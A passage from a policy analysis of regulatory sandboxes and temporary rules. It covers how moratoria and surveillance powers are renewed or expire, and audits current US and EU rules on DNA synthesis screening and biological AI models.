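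CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), a policy note based on a workshop and other expert contributions, recommends treating a record with no failures as a sign of under-reporting. If one test in five normally fails, the chance that 20 independent tests all succeed is 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 1%. An authority that reports 20 successes out of 20 has probably either admitted unusually easy projects or left out failures.

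However, requiring participants to report failures publicly would give developers another reason to avoid sandboxes. Ahern notes that they may already stay away for fear of what regulators will find "under the hood". The policy note suggests two layers of reporting: a confidential technical file for regulators and a public account of how the project dealt with legal problems and risks. That seems a fair compromise if the public layer includes failed projects.

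### Regulators who grow close to participants

A sandbox works best when firms tell the regulator things they would normally keep to themselves. Ranchordas and Vinci point out that regular contact with the regulator also gives firms a chance to steer its decisions towards their own interests, the classic form of regulatory capture. Allen worries more about "cognitive capture", which needs no favours or pressure. An official who learns about a technology mainly from the people selling it may start to see it as they do, especially if the technology is hard to understand. Borrowing a term from Ahern, Allen adds that the regulator may become a "cheerleader" for the firms it has chosen and hesitate to share what it learns with other authorities.

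The best evidence comes from Canada. A study by law professor Doug Sarro, cited by Allen, found that provincial securities regulators kept using sandbox tools to oversee crypto trading platforms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. The regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar one in ordinary securities trading, or after it had harmed consumers badly enough to attract public attention. This looks like capture, which would call for more independent regulators. But the regulators may simply not have understood a new market, in which case they would need more expertise.

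One way to look for capture is to compare former participants with similar firms that never took part. If the two groups have the same rate of complaints but the regulator inspects former participants half as often, it may be favouring them.

Most of the proposed remedies bring in someone with less at stake. Brown and Piroska want more bodies to be able to block a decision. *From Blueprint to Reality* (Genicot 2024), a report on the AI Act's sandboxes, recommends separate channels for legal guidance and technical support, because a regulator that also provided technical services could have a conflict of interest. CybeRights Center suggests that officials review one another's assessments. Allen stresses technical expertise within the regulator and consultation with independent researchers and consumer groups.

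Allen also doubts that regulators need to relax any rules to learn. She cites a UN-backed 2019 report, which found that regulators could resolve most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without a live test. An advice office that talks to 500 firms also has less stake in the success of any one of them. But the Datasphere Initiative's *How Sandboxes Drive Innovation and Smarter Regulation* argues from examples in finance, privacy and health that sandboxes can make a difference, depending on their goals, the regulators and the participants. Both could be right, since a live test is useful for learning how real users behave, but many firms only want to know what a rule means.

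### Opponents and supporters of the rule

Firms that want a rule to end can overstate its cost. In the worked example, developers would need to overstate the testing rule's cost by only a little more than 20% to make it appear to exceed the benefit. An auditor should be suspicious if the costs reported to legislators exceed those in the firms' own accounts, or if many estimates fall just above a published threshold. CybeRights Center proposes that cost alone should never justify relaxing a requirement. This would make inflated estimates less useful, but it could also keep rules whose true cost exceeds their benefit, so auditing the estimates is better.

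Opponents can also withhold data. In the evaluation plan for the hypothetical rule, the reporting duty continues only if models on quarterly reports pass a safeguard check at a rate at least 15 percentage points higher than models on yearly reports. Suppose 16 of 23 quarterly models and 9 of 22 yearly models would pass, a difference of 29 points. If a large developer refuses the check for eight of the quarterly models that would pass, only 15 quarterly models are checked and 8 pass. The difference falls to 12 points, below the 15 needed to keep the duty.

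Refusals concentrated in one group are the warning sign. The statute should make the checks compulsory and fine developers that refuse. Before the trial begins, the evaluation plan should also specify how to treat missing results, so that nobody gains by withholding them. In this case the evaluator would count the eight missing models as passes, which restores the 29 points.

Supporters of a rule are more likely to measure its success by activity. A regulator could announce that gene synthesis firms had screened two million orders, but this would not show how many dangerous orders got through. Counting flagged orders can be worse, because false alarms add to the total, so a less accurate tool gives the regulator a more impressive figure. The remedy is to set the main outcome measure in advance, such as the share of disguised dangerous orders that firms miss. Legislators should not treat the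 rule as a success because activity figures are rising if nobody is measuring the miss rate.

CybeRights Center recommends that everyone agree beforehand not to use failed cases as an argument for relaxing or simplifying a rule. This makes some sense, because a firm could fail on purpose to discredit a duty it dislikes. But the agreement could also help the rule's supporters game a trial, because no result could then count against the rule. If 15 of 20 competent firms cannot meet a documentation duty even with the regulator's help, legislators should be free to conclude that the duty is badly designed.

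### Which countermeasures have evidence behind them

Regulators do not seem to have tested any of the main countermeasures by comparing sandboxes with and without it. The evidence comes mostly from other kinds of trial, and it is strongest for random admission, followed by outside evaluators, mandatory failure reports and published refusals.

Random admission among eligible applicants comes first among the countermeasures because random assignment worked in the Tick Size Pilot, where the control group kept evaluators from attributing a general rise in trading to the new rules. A lottery would also stop officials from picking likely successes, and the losing applicants would serve as a comparison group. It would not attract firms that don't apply, and a sandbox that admits as few firms as the FCA's now does would need several years to produce clear results.

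The evidence for outside evaluators is good but less direct. In the SEC's short-sale trial, outside researchers could check the staff's conclusions and one another's. But outsiders can do little without data, and the FCA's sandbox team referred Brown and Piroska to what was already public. An evaluator therefore needs a legal right to see complaints, refunds and failed tests, and an independent budget.

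Support for mandatory failure reports comes mainly from expert opinion and from the fact that leaving out failures inflates the published success rate. Nobody seems to have measured how many firms would stop applying if they had to disclose failures.

Of the four measures, publishing refusals has the least evidence behind it. The FCA has released its totals, but these do not show whether it turned away the riskier products. A useful list would give each refused applicant's product type, risk level and reason for refusal, but not its name, since a public refusal could scare off investors. Publishing such a list is probably the cheapest of the four measures, and outsiders need it to check that a lottery was fair.

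A sandbox for biological AI models could not choose among all applicants by lottery, because some projects would be too dangerous to admit. A biosafety authority would first have to exclude those, leaving the rest for the lottery. The results would then apply only to projects judged safe enough to test, so legislators should not use them to relax the rules for the excluded ones.

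## How temporary rules become permanent, and when they end

As in the worked example, a temporary rule that legislators always renew is worth no more than a permanent one. Switzerland has kept such a rule in force for more than twenty years, although its government commissioned a large evaluation within weeks of the rule's start.

### Switzerland's five-year ban

On 27 November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Scientists could still run field trials. According to the Swiss government's *Erläuternder Bericht zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2020), the campaigners mainly wanted Swiss farmers to be able to sell their produce as GM-free and the law to respect public distrust of GM food. The delay would also give scientists time to gather evidence and legislators time to write rules that protected conventional farms.

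The government started the evaluation, a national research programme called NRP 59, in December 2005. It had a budget of 12 million francs and ran from 2007 to 2011, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Benefits and Risks of the Deliberate Release of Genetically Modified Plants*. The final report was due in mid-2012, about a year and a half after the moratorium was due to end, so the government asked to extend the moratorium by three years, as the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009) explains. Every canton and all the farmers' organisations agreed. Opponents included researchers, who were supposed to benefit from the extra time.

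In February 2012, six months before the programme's results came out, Markus Ritter, a farmer and member of parliament, proposed extending the ban to 2017, and 121 of the 200 members of his chamber backed him. The programme reported in August that GM plants posed "no risk of any kind for health or the environment", in the words of TagesWoche's *Scientists’ findings don’t satisfy politicians*. Parliament passed the extension in 2013 as part of a farm policy package and changed only the date.

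| Decision | New end date | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | November 2010 | GM-free marketing, public distrust, time for research and rules |
| 2010 | November 2013 | NRP 59 had not finished |
| 2013 | November 2017 | Public distrust, GM-free marketing |
| 2017 | December 2021 | The same |
| 2022 | December 2025 | Too little data on new techniques such as gene editing |
| 2025 | December 2030 | The replacement law was late |

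Disregard for evidence only partly explains this history. NRP 59 could show that GM crops were safe, but not that the Swiss wanted them. TagesWoche cites surveys in which only a quarter of consumers were willing to eat GM plants. Greenpeace objected that the health findings came from a review of existing studies, many of them funded by industry, and that small field trials cannot reveal the effects of growing crops on an industrial scale. If Greenpeace is right about field trials, the moratorium prevents Switzerland from producing the evidence that might end it. Swiss legislators could still use evidence from countries that have grown GM crops on a large scale for decades.

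Parliament also avoided writing the rules that would have to replace the ban. In 2017 it rejected a government plan for special zones where farmers could grow GM crops, and deleted the government's duty to draft rules for the period after the moratorium. In the next extension it ordered the government to submit a bill by mid-2024 on plants made with newer techniques. The government missed that deadline and then moved its own target to early 2026. In *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024), the lower house's science committee (Kommission für Wissenschaft, Bildung und Kultur des Nationalrates) proposed extending the moratorium by two more years. It skipped the usual public consultation because everyone's position was already known.

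The government asked for a five-year extension of the moratorium instead of a two-year one, and got it. Swissinfo reports that nobody in the upper house voted against the extension. The national business federation, economiesuisse, complained in *Gentech-Moratorium* that the government was dragging out the new law. By June 2026 that law was still a draft, according to scienceindustries' *New breeding methods* (2026), while the EU had just adopted looser rules for gene-edited plants. Jurists at the University of St. Gallen's *Gentechnikrecht im Wandel* project argue that the moratorium needs rethinking because science increasingly shows that GM plants are no riskier than conventional ones. If the moratorium ends on its current date, it will have lasted 25 years.

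### Surveillance powers in France and the United States

France's Intelligence Act of July 2015 let the security services run algorithms on communications data held by telecoms companies. The algorithms search records of who contacts whom and when, but not the content of messages, for patterns that suggest a terrorist threat. Parliament allowed this as an experiment until the end of 2018 and asked the government for a report by the middle of that year.

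The services started the first algorithm in October 2017, 27 months after the law passed. That month, parliament extended the experiment to the end of 2020, in the counterterrorism law that replaced France's state of emergency. It added another year in 2020 because the pandemic had disrupted its timetable, then made the power permanent in July 2021. Only three algorithms were running by 2020, and the details of their results are classified, so outsiders cannot judge whether the experiment justified making the power permanent. In 2024 parliament began a new experiment that extended the technique to foreign interference.

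A law passed in May 2023 for the Paris Olympics allowed a trial of algorithmic video surveillance, in which software searched camera images for events such as crowd surges, abandoned bags and people entering closed areas. The law banned facial recognition, and the trial was to end on 31 March 2025. An independent committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux evaluated the trial and found uneven results. For example, the software was fairly good at spotting people in closed areas but poor at spotting abandoned objects.

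In September 2024, before the committee had reported, the Paris police chief told members of parliament that he favoured an extension. The committee reported in January 2025, and parliament then voted to continue the trial into 2027 through an amendment to a transport security bill. In April 2025, after the trial had ended, the Constitutional Council struck down the amendment because it had too little to do with the original bill. The government's bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics included a revival of the trial until the end of 2027.

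The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 put an expiry date of 31 December 2005 on 16 of its surveillance provisions. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It repeatedly extended the other two, on wiretaps that follow a suspect between devices and on access to business records, before they lapsed in March 2020. The House and Senate each passed a bill to renew them but never agreed on a common text. Investigators could still use both powers in cases that had begun before the lapse.

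### Two rules that ended

New Zealand's moratorium on releasing GM organisms is the closest comparison to Switzerland's. After a 14-month inquiry, a royal commission recommended in July 2001 that the country proceed with caution. The government then barred applications for commercial release for two years, until 29 October 2003, to allow time for more research and better rules.

In October 2003 New Zealand's parliament passed the New Organisms and Other Matters Act, which let the regulator approve a release subject to conditions, such as limits on where a crop may grow. The moratorium ended on its original date, despite large protests and fierce opposition from the Green Party. Twenty years later, the country's farmers still grew no GM crops commercially, because anyone who wanted to release one had to pass a demanding approval process.

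The EU's temporary rule allowing message scanning ended too, but it soon came back. In December 2020, EU privacy law began to cover webmail and messaging services, which made it unclear whether their voluntary scanning for child abuse material was legal. A 2021 regulation exempted this scanning from parts of the law until August 2024, to give legislators time to agree on a lasting framework. The Commission proposed that framework in May 2022, but negotiations were still unfinished in 2024, so legislators extended the exemption to 3 April 2026. By then, the Commission had reported that it had too little data to say whether the exemption was proportionate.

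The Commission proposed a second extension, to April 2028, only on 19 December 2025, fifteen weeks before the exemption ran out. EDRi, a digital rights group that opposes mass scanning, argues in *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026) that EU laws usually take at least a year, and suspects the Commission of using the deadline to prevent changes. The Council supported the proposal without amendment, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026), but Parliament wanted an earlier end date and a narrower exemption. The talks failed on 16 March. Ten days later Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), and the exemption then expired.

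It is unclear how much changed in practice. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would continue their voluntary measures, according to apd.cat's *100% of providers lose legal protection to scan messages* (2026). Firms may stop complying the same day a duty lapses, as one did for American chemical plants, but after a permission lapses, someone has to enforce the ordinary law against firms that carry on.

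Less than four months later, on 23 July 2026, member states adopted a new exemption, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). The text in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) has the exemption expire on 3 April 2028, the date the Commission had originally wanted.

### The six cases compared

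| Rule | Original term | Planned evaluation | What it found | What legislators did | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss GM crop moratorium | 2005–2010 | Research programme, due in 2012 | No special risk to the environment | Extended it five times | In force until the end of 2030 |
| French analysis of communications data | 2015–2018 | Government reports | Details classified | Extended it twice, then removed the end date | Permanent since 2021 |
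| French video surveillance | 2023–2025 | Independent committee | Uneven performance | Voted for an extension that the Constitutional Council struck down | Ended in 2025; revival included in the 2030 Olympics bill |
| PATRIOT Act sunsets | 2001–2005 | No set study | No single finding | Made 14 of 16 provisions permanent | The other two lapsed in 2020 |
| New Zealand GM moratorium | 2001–2003 | Royal commission, finished beforehand | Proceed with caution | Passed replacement rules | Ended in 2003 |
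| EU message scanning | 2021–2024 | Commission report | Too little data | Extended it, let it lapse, then revived it | In force until April 2028 |

These six cases can show how temporary rules last or end, but not how often each happens. If half of six randomly chosen rules had become permanent, the true share could still plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. These six are also far from random, because people write more about temporary rules that caused disputes or outlived their purpose than about rules that expired quietly. Most of the temporary laws that Bar-Siman-Tov studied in Israel did expire.

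### Why legislators keep renewing

Legislators who let a rule end risk blame for whatever happens next. If a terrorist attack follows the end of a surveillance power, reporters will look up who voted against it, even if the power would not have helped. The harm from renewing a useless power is spread over millions of people, most of whom never notice. After the EU's exemption ended, critics accused the European Parliament of voting not to protect children, although Parliament reported that it had backed a narrower extension by 458 votes to 103 two weeks before the final vote. But blame doesn't always bring a rule back. Congress has not restored the chemical security programme, perhaps because no attack has drawn attention to the gap.

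A rule also creates groups that want to keep it. The moratorium lets Swiss farmers market their produce as GM-free, and the United States and Canada have called it protectionist. The committee that proposed the 2024 extension saw no noticeable effect on the Swiss economy. Opponents have little reason to fight a rule that helps a well-organised group and does little economic harm to everyone else. But the farmers' lobby may not have decided the matter, because most Swiss consumers also distrusted GM food.

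Renewals often pass inside bills that legislators feel they cannot reject. The Swiss extension of 2013 was part of the farm policy package, and France extended the authorisation for its algorithms in the law that ended the state of emergency. The US Congress extended the remaining PATRIOT Act provisions in a defence spending act in 2009 and in a stopgap budget in 2019, when members who objected to the surveillance powers had to vote against funding for the whole government. France's video trial ended on time because the Constitutional Council enforces a rule against unrelated amendments.

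Evaluations often come too late to affect the decision. NRP 59 was due after the original Swiss moratorium ended, and French members of parliament extended the use of algorithms in the month the first algorithm started. The new EU exemption has the same problem. The Commission must report 18 months after the exemption enters into force, around the end of January 2028 if it took effect soon after its adoption. The exemption expires about two months later. In 2026, legislators could not reach an agreement in fifteen weeks, so they will probably have to decide on the next extension before they have read the report.

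The Swiss extensions, like those of the chemical security programme, never reopened the rule itself. The science committee noted in 2024 that the moratorium had been the same in substance since 2005. New reasons to extend it kept appearing. After NRP 59 had dealt with older GM crops, gene editing raised questions that the older research could not answer, and then the government needed more time for its bill. Each reason was sensible on its own, but if any new development justifies another extension, a moratorium on a fast-moving technology will never end.

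### Do expiry dates entrench powers?

The legal scholar Emily Berman argued in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013) that expiry dates on counterterrorism powers can entrench the powers they are supposed to limit. An expiry date makes it easier to pass a far-reaching power in a crisis, because doubters can tell themselves it is temporary. By the renewal vote, agencies have built the power into their work, and legislators fear blame if they let it lapse. Renewal then makes an emergency measure look like a considered choice, even if legislators learned little before voting.

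The PATRIOT Act's record fits Berman's argument well. Fourteen of the 16 temporary provisions became permanent within five years, and the French algorithms took six. But the argument depends on what Congress would have passed in October 2001 without expiry dates, which nobody can observe. If it would have passed the same powers permanently, the dates entrenched nothing and eventually ended two provisions. If it would have passed weaker powers, Berman is right that the dates did harm. The first possibility is more likely for most of the Act, given the mood in Congress six weeks after the September 11 attacks.

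Defenders of expiry dates reply that a renewal gives critics leverage even when the power survives. Supporters of the 2006 renewal accepted audits by the Justice Department's inspector general to get it passed. In 2007 the inspector general reported that the FBI had widely misused national security letters, which demand customer records without a judge's approval. The power to issue these letters was permanent, but its abuse came to light through an audit conceded to renew other powers. In 2015 the approaching expiry of the business records provision helped reformers end the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

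That second success depended on a leak as well as an expiry date. Congress had renewed the same provision in 2010 and 2011, when the public did not know that the government was using it for bulk collection. By 2015, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, had leaked documents about the programme. An expiry date gives legislators an occasion to negotiate changes, but they may not know which changes to seek if the facts are secret.

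The EU case supports the defenders, with a similar limit. In March 2026 Parliament made three demands. It wanted the exemption to end in August 2027, and to exclude both end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, and traffic data, such as who sent a message and when. Parliament won one of these demands by letting the rule lapse. The July version excludes encrypted messages, but it still covers traffic data and runs until April 2028. If the exemption had been permanent, Parliament would have had little chance of winning even that, because only the Commission can propose a change to EU law, and the Commission wanted the exemption unchanged.

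Berman's argument and the reply can both be true, because amendments can make a power both less harmful and easier to keep. This is a good result for legislators who think a power is sometimes needed, but those who think it should not exist may find that each set of safeguards makes the next renewal harder to oppose.

### What was in place where rules ended

All six rules had a fixed expiry date and none renewed automatically, so these features alone cannot explain why only some ended. In the EU and the US, the rules lapsed because two bodies had to agree on a renewal text and could not. The PATRIOT Act provisions lapsed even though both chambers had voted to renew them in some form. Requiring several bodies to agree makes habitual renewal harder, but it also makes accidental lapses more likely. An accidental lapse is a bad way to end a safety rule whose loss could do permanent harm.

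France's rule against unrelated amendments is a safer limit. A majority can still renew a temporary rule, but only in a bill on a related subject. Drafters elsewhere could require a separate bill for each renewal, though this would bind a legislature only if a court enforced it under the constitution.

New Zealand had the most useful arrangement. The main inquiry finished before the moratorium began, so nobody had to extend the moratorium to wait for it. A new approval system was ready to take over, so legislators could let the moratorium lapse without leaving a gap, which made the decision much easier to defend. Switzerland also had a licensing law, but parliament had refused to add rules for keeping GM and conventional crops apart, and the lack of those rules became a reason to keep the ban.

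A deadline for the replacement rules helps only if missing it has consequences. The Swiss government was supposed to deliver its bill by mid-2024 and expected to be up to 21 months late, yet parliament extended the moratorium by five years. Drafters could limit any extension to the length of the delay that caused it. The Swiss moratorium would then have run until about September 2027, close to the date the science committee had first proposed.

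## How provisional current rules on AI and biology are

The main American and European rules on gene synthesis and biological AI models, whether in force or only proposed, have no expiry dates. Some would be much easier to end than others, because a president can withdraw a policy alone, while a statute stays until legislators repeal it. An audit of such a rule has to cover six points: whether it expires, whether anyone must review it, what evidence the review uses, who decides, how restrictions are lifted, and what happens if nobody acts.

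### The threshold that lasted fifteen months

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report to the federal government on the largest models they were training, including how they protected the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. The requirement generally began at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but at 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In 2024 Bloomfield's group proposed safety evaluations for biological models, with a main threshold of about 10<sup>26</sup>, a thousand times higher than the order's. Part of the gap exists because reporting is a lighter duty than safety evaluation, but its size suggests that any number chosen then was close to a guess.

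The order let the Commerce Department revise the thresholds. It had no end date and did not require anyone to check whether the reports were useful. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in an order that also rescinded dozens of his predecessor's other decisions. He did not have to show that the biological threshold was wrong. A month later, the Arc Institute released Evo 2, which was well above that threshold.

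The legal form made this quick. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation on reporting by AI developers in September 2024 but had not finalized it. To repeal a final regulation, the department would normally have had to publish a proposal, invite comments and defend its reasons in court if anyone sued. Repealing a statute would have required a vote in both chambers of Congress.

A rule that is easy to remove will not necessarily change with the evidence. The reporting threshold was about as easy to remove as a rule can be, but it ended because of an election rather than new evidence.

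### Screening as a condition of federal money

*White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening* explains that the same executive order required a framework for screening synthetic DNA, to reduce the risk that people misuse advanced AI models. The White House released the framework in April 2024 and made following it a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. The framework was a separate document, so revoking the order did not remove it. But in May 2025 President Trump told agencies to revise or replace it, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office.

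The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the new requirements. Researchers with federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) through a screener that NIST has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can immediately lose their funding and go up to five years without federal money, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance, according to CITI Program's *National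 Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

The policy calls for a review at least every four years. If the four years run from publication, the first review is due by November 2030. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, so by then reviewers will have about three years of full operation to study, which should be enough to learn something. But a new president will take office in January 2029 and could withdraw the policy before anyone has reviewed it.

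It could also fail without anyone deciding to end it, because NIST's duties depend on available funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which summarises reporting by *Science*, includes a warning from the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money. If NIST had verified no screeners by October 2027, no supplier could qualify, and officials would have to postpone the requirement or leave laboratories with nowhere to buy DNA.

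*H.R. 3029* (2026), which the U.S. House of Representatives passed in July 2026, would help a little. It would authorise $5 million a year for NIST's work on screening from 2027 to 2031, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Oddly, this puts an end date on the money for testing screeners but not on the duty to screen. If Congress did not renew the funding, the checks would continue without new evidence about them.

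Experts quoted by 王 also see gaps that may call for stricter rules. Kevin Esvelt of MIT notes that someone could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about benchtop machines already in laboratories, because the policy covers only new machines and encourages manufacturers to buy back existing ones. Provisional rules have to allow for tightening as well as relaxing, and a review every four years is a slow way to do either.

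### A stopgap with no end date

The federal policy does not cover privately funded laboratories and companies. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), would cover them. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for everyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make them, to people in the United States. Sellers would have to screen orders and customers, and a shared system would look for people who split an order for a dangerous sequence between suppliers, which would address Esvelt's concern. Auditors would send test orders at random intervals. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000.

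In the bill's opening statement, its sponsors, Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, call screening a "stopgap" while the government develops a comprehensive biosecurity strategy. That word has no legal effect, and the operative sections require the Commerce Department to "establish and maintain" the rules, with no expiry date and no provision ending them once the strategy is ready.

The deadlines don't suit a stopgap either. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would have 90 days to assess federal oversight of biosecurity and plan improvements, and at most another 90 to start carrying out the plan. Commerce's screening rules would not be due for a year, so they could arrive six months after work began on the system that would replace them. The assessment must consider how to consolidate the screening rules with others, so the new system would most likely absorb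 them.

The bill would require Commerce to review and update the rules at least every two years. This is stronger than most review clauses, because Commerce must update the rules as well as report on them. However, the bill doesn't specify what evidence the review should use. Commerce could adjust the duty to screen, but ending it would take another act of Congress.

Restrictions are most likely to accumulate in the list of "sequences of concern". Officials could add sequences provisionally through a fast procedure, which might partly rely on software that scans new scientific papers. The bill has no comparable procedure for removing them and no deadline for confirming provisional entries. Sequences could still be removed, since members of the public could recommend changes and officials would have to review the list regularly. The bill also exempts clearly harmless sequences, but only from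 the checks on customers.

Adding a sequence to the list should be faster than removing one, as in the model clause, because a dangerous sequence missing from the list could do permanent harm. That risk justifies adding an entry quickly and provisionally, but not leaving it unexamined for ten years.

Commerce would also report to Congress every year, and the only figure the bill specifies for these reports is the number of suppliers that have passed verification. That number measures activity, although the audits would also produce a miss rate.

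As of mid-November 2026, neither S. 3741 nor H.R. 10197, a House bill on the same subject, was law. The House bill was introduced on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. Both bills will expire if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The sponsors will therefore probably need a new text, and they could add a deadline for provisional entries.

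### The governance sandbox at NIST

S. 3741 would also have NIST set up a "biotechnology governance sandbox" within a year. NIST would test new biosecurity tools in secure settings, and outside experts would help to develop and test "appropriate levels and methods of governance". This sandbox differs from those described so far because the bill mentions no sandbox plans, waivers or end dates.

Testing methods of governance is closer to experimental law than anything the AI Act's sandboxes can do. NIST might try two customer checks on the same 500 fictitious buyers and find that one catches twice as many impostors. But the bill does not let NIST put real suppliers under different legal duties, and after the D.C. Circuit struck down the SEC's fee pilot, an agency would be unwise to try that without clear authority. NIST could therefore use the sandbox to compare screening methods, but could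 hardly learn from it what happens when a duty is absent.

NIST would report to the Commerce Secretary each year on whether any promising strategies had emerged. The White House office would have to consider them while carrying out its plan for biosecurity oversight. The timing is again awkward, because the office could start that work six months before the sandbox has to open and well over a year before the first annual report. The bill doesn't require anyone to publish the reports or respond to them by a set date. Sending them to Congress would take almost no effort and would give the biennial review some of the evidence it lacks.

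### The European Biotech Act

The EU's AI Act imposes few duties for most biological AI models. The main EU proposal on biological misuse is the European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025). Most of it aims to help health biotechnology companies, for instance through faster clinical trials and permits, but one chapter would require companies to screen transactions in "biotechnology products of concern", such as synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens, and report suspicious ones. Companies would also have to keep records, according to *EU Biotech Act*, a guide by the law firm White & Case. The Commission argues that differing or missing national rules raise companies' costs and weaken prevention.

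An annex lists the products, and the Commission could add or remove entries through delegated acts. This is more balanced than the American bill, although the power to remove entries doesn't give officials a reason to use it. EESC (2026), an opinion from the committee that represents employers, unions and other groups in EU lawmaking, supports the list but also calls for licensing the buyers, as governments do for chemicals used to make illegal drugs.

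Under the Act's review clause, the Commission would evaluate it five years after it starts to apply and every five years after that. Five years is a long time for this technology, and the wait is harder to defend because the Commission proposed the Act without an impact assessment, citing political urgency. The supporting analysis, the European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2026), is dated 26 May 2026, more than five months after the proposal.

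The proposal contains several sandboxes:

| Sandbox | What it admits | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| EU-level, for health biotechnology | Early-stage products outside existing EU health law | The Commission recommends a legal route to market |
| Veterinary | Technologies and products whose marketing no EU law governs | Products already authorised can normally stay on the market |
| Substances of human origin, such as blood, tissues and cells | Innovations that cannot yet meet the ordinary rules in full | Initial authorisations end with the sandbox |
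| Food and feed | Innovative technologies, but not novel foods | Not settled in the Commission's summary |

The EU-level sandbox would have a plan, a fixed duration and supervision, according to OncoDaily's *Can the European Biotech Act Make Europe a Global Biotech Leader?*. It is mainly a way to find out which law applies to an unusual new product. The proposal defines biotechnology products so broadly that the developer of an AI design tool might argue for admission, but identifying the health law that covers the tool would not show whether people could misuse it.

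The exclusion of novel foods matters most to makers of cultivated meat, who have a sandbox in Britain. *EU Biotech Act a ‘missed opportunity’ for food innovation* (2025), by GFI Europe, a think tank that supports such products, objects to the exclusion.

A product authorised in the veterinary sandbox keeps its authorisation when the sandbox closes, unless the Commission closed the sandbox to protect health. This gives companies certainty, but it lets a temporary scheme create permanent authorisations. The rule for the human-tissue sandbox is safer, since a product must qualify under the ordinary law once the test ends. All these sandboxes test products, so none would show whether screening DNA orders prevents misuse.

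The regulation is still far from adoption. On 16 June 2026, health ministers agreed their position on a companion directive about genetically modified microorganisms and organs, but held only a first debate on the regulation itself, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive and opens discussions*. The question in the background note for that debate, the Council of the European Union's *European Biotech Act I Regulation* (2026), was how to boost health biotechnology. Parliament had not yet set its position even on the directive, ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive* reports. A separate proposal on industrial biotechnology was due later in 2026, according to Amand-Eeckhout's *European biotech act* (2026).

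### The six points compared

| | Biological model threshold (revoked) | US screening policy (being phased in) | S. 3741 (bill) | European Biotech Act (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | None | None | None | None |
| Duty to review | Commerce was to update the numbers | At least every four years | At least every two years, with an update | Every five years |
| Evidence for the review | None required | NIST's tests, if it has the money | None named, though audits would supply some | The Commission's own evaluation |
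| Who decides | The president; Commerce for the numbers | The White House; NIST for the list of sequences | Congress for the duty; Commerce for the rules and the list | Parliament and Council for the duty; the Commission for the annex |
| How restrictions come off | A new executive order | A new White House policy | Ordinary review of the list; repeal of the duty by statute | A delegated act for the annex; an amending law for the duty |
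| If nobody acts | It would have continued | It continues, but NIST's work may stop | The duty and the provisional entries continue | The duty and the annex continue |

Every rule in the table continues by default, and no finding about risk would end any of them automatically. A president can easily reverse the two American executive measures, but can do so without looking at the evidence. The bill and the European proposal would be more stable, and the Commerce Department or the European Commission could correct their details. Only legislators could end the duty to screen, and they would have no deadline for considering whether to do so.

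### Should the duty to screen expire?

Support for a lasting duty to screen is broad. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Suppliers have a commercial motive as well as a public-interest one, because those that already screen must compete with companies that save money by not screening, and a law would put the same cost on both.

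*Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that "policy whiplash" between administrations could undermine suppliers' incentives to adopt screening. ARI therefore wants a statute to require screening, with a process for updating the technical guidance without new legislation. An expiry date would bring back some of the uncertainty that the statute is meant to remove, and with it the risk of half-hearted compliance.

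The usual argument for permanence is that screening is cheap, and the formula from the worked example shows why this matters so much. Suppose the hypothetical rule cost 5 a year instead of 50, with every other figure unchanged. Over ten years, a permanent rule would be worth 550 and a decision on the evidence 571. Because an expiry date would save so little, it would be worthwhile only if legislators were at least 26 times as likely to decide on the evidence as to let the rule lapse by accident. At the original cost of 50, they needed to be only about half as likely.

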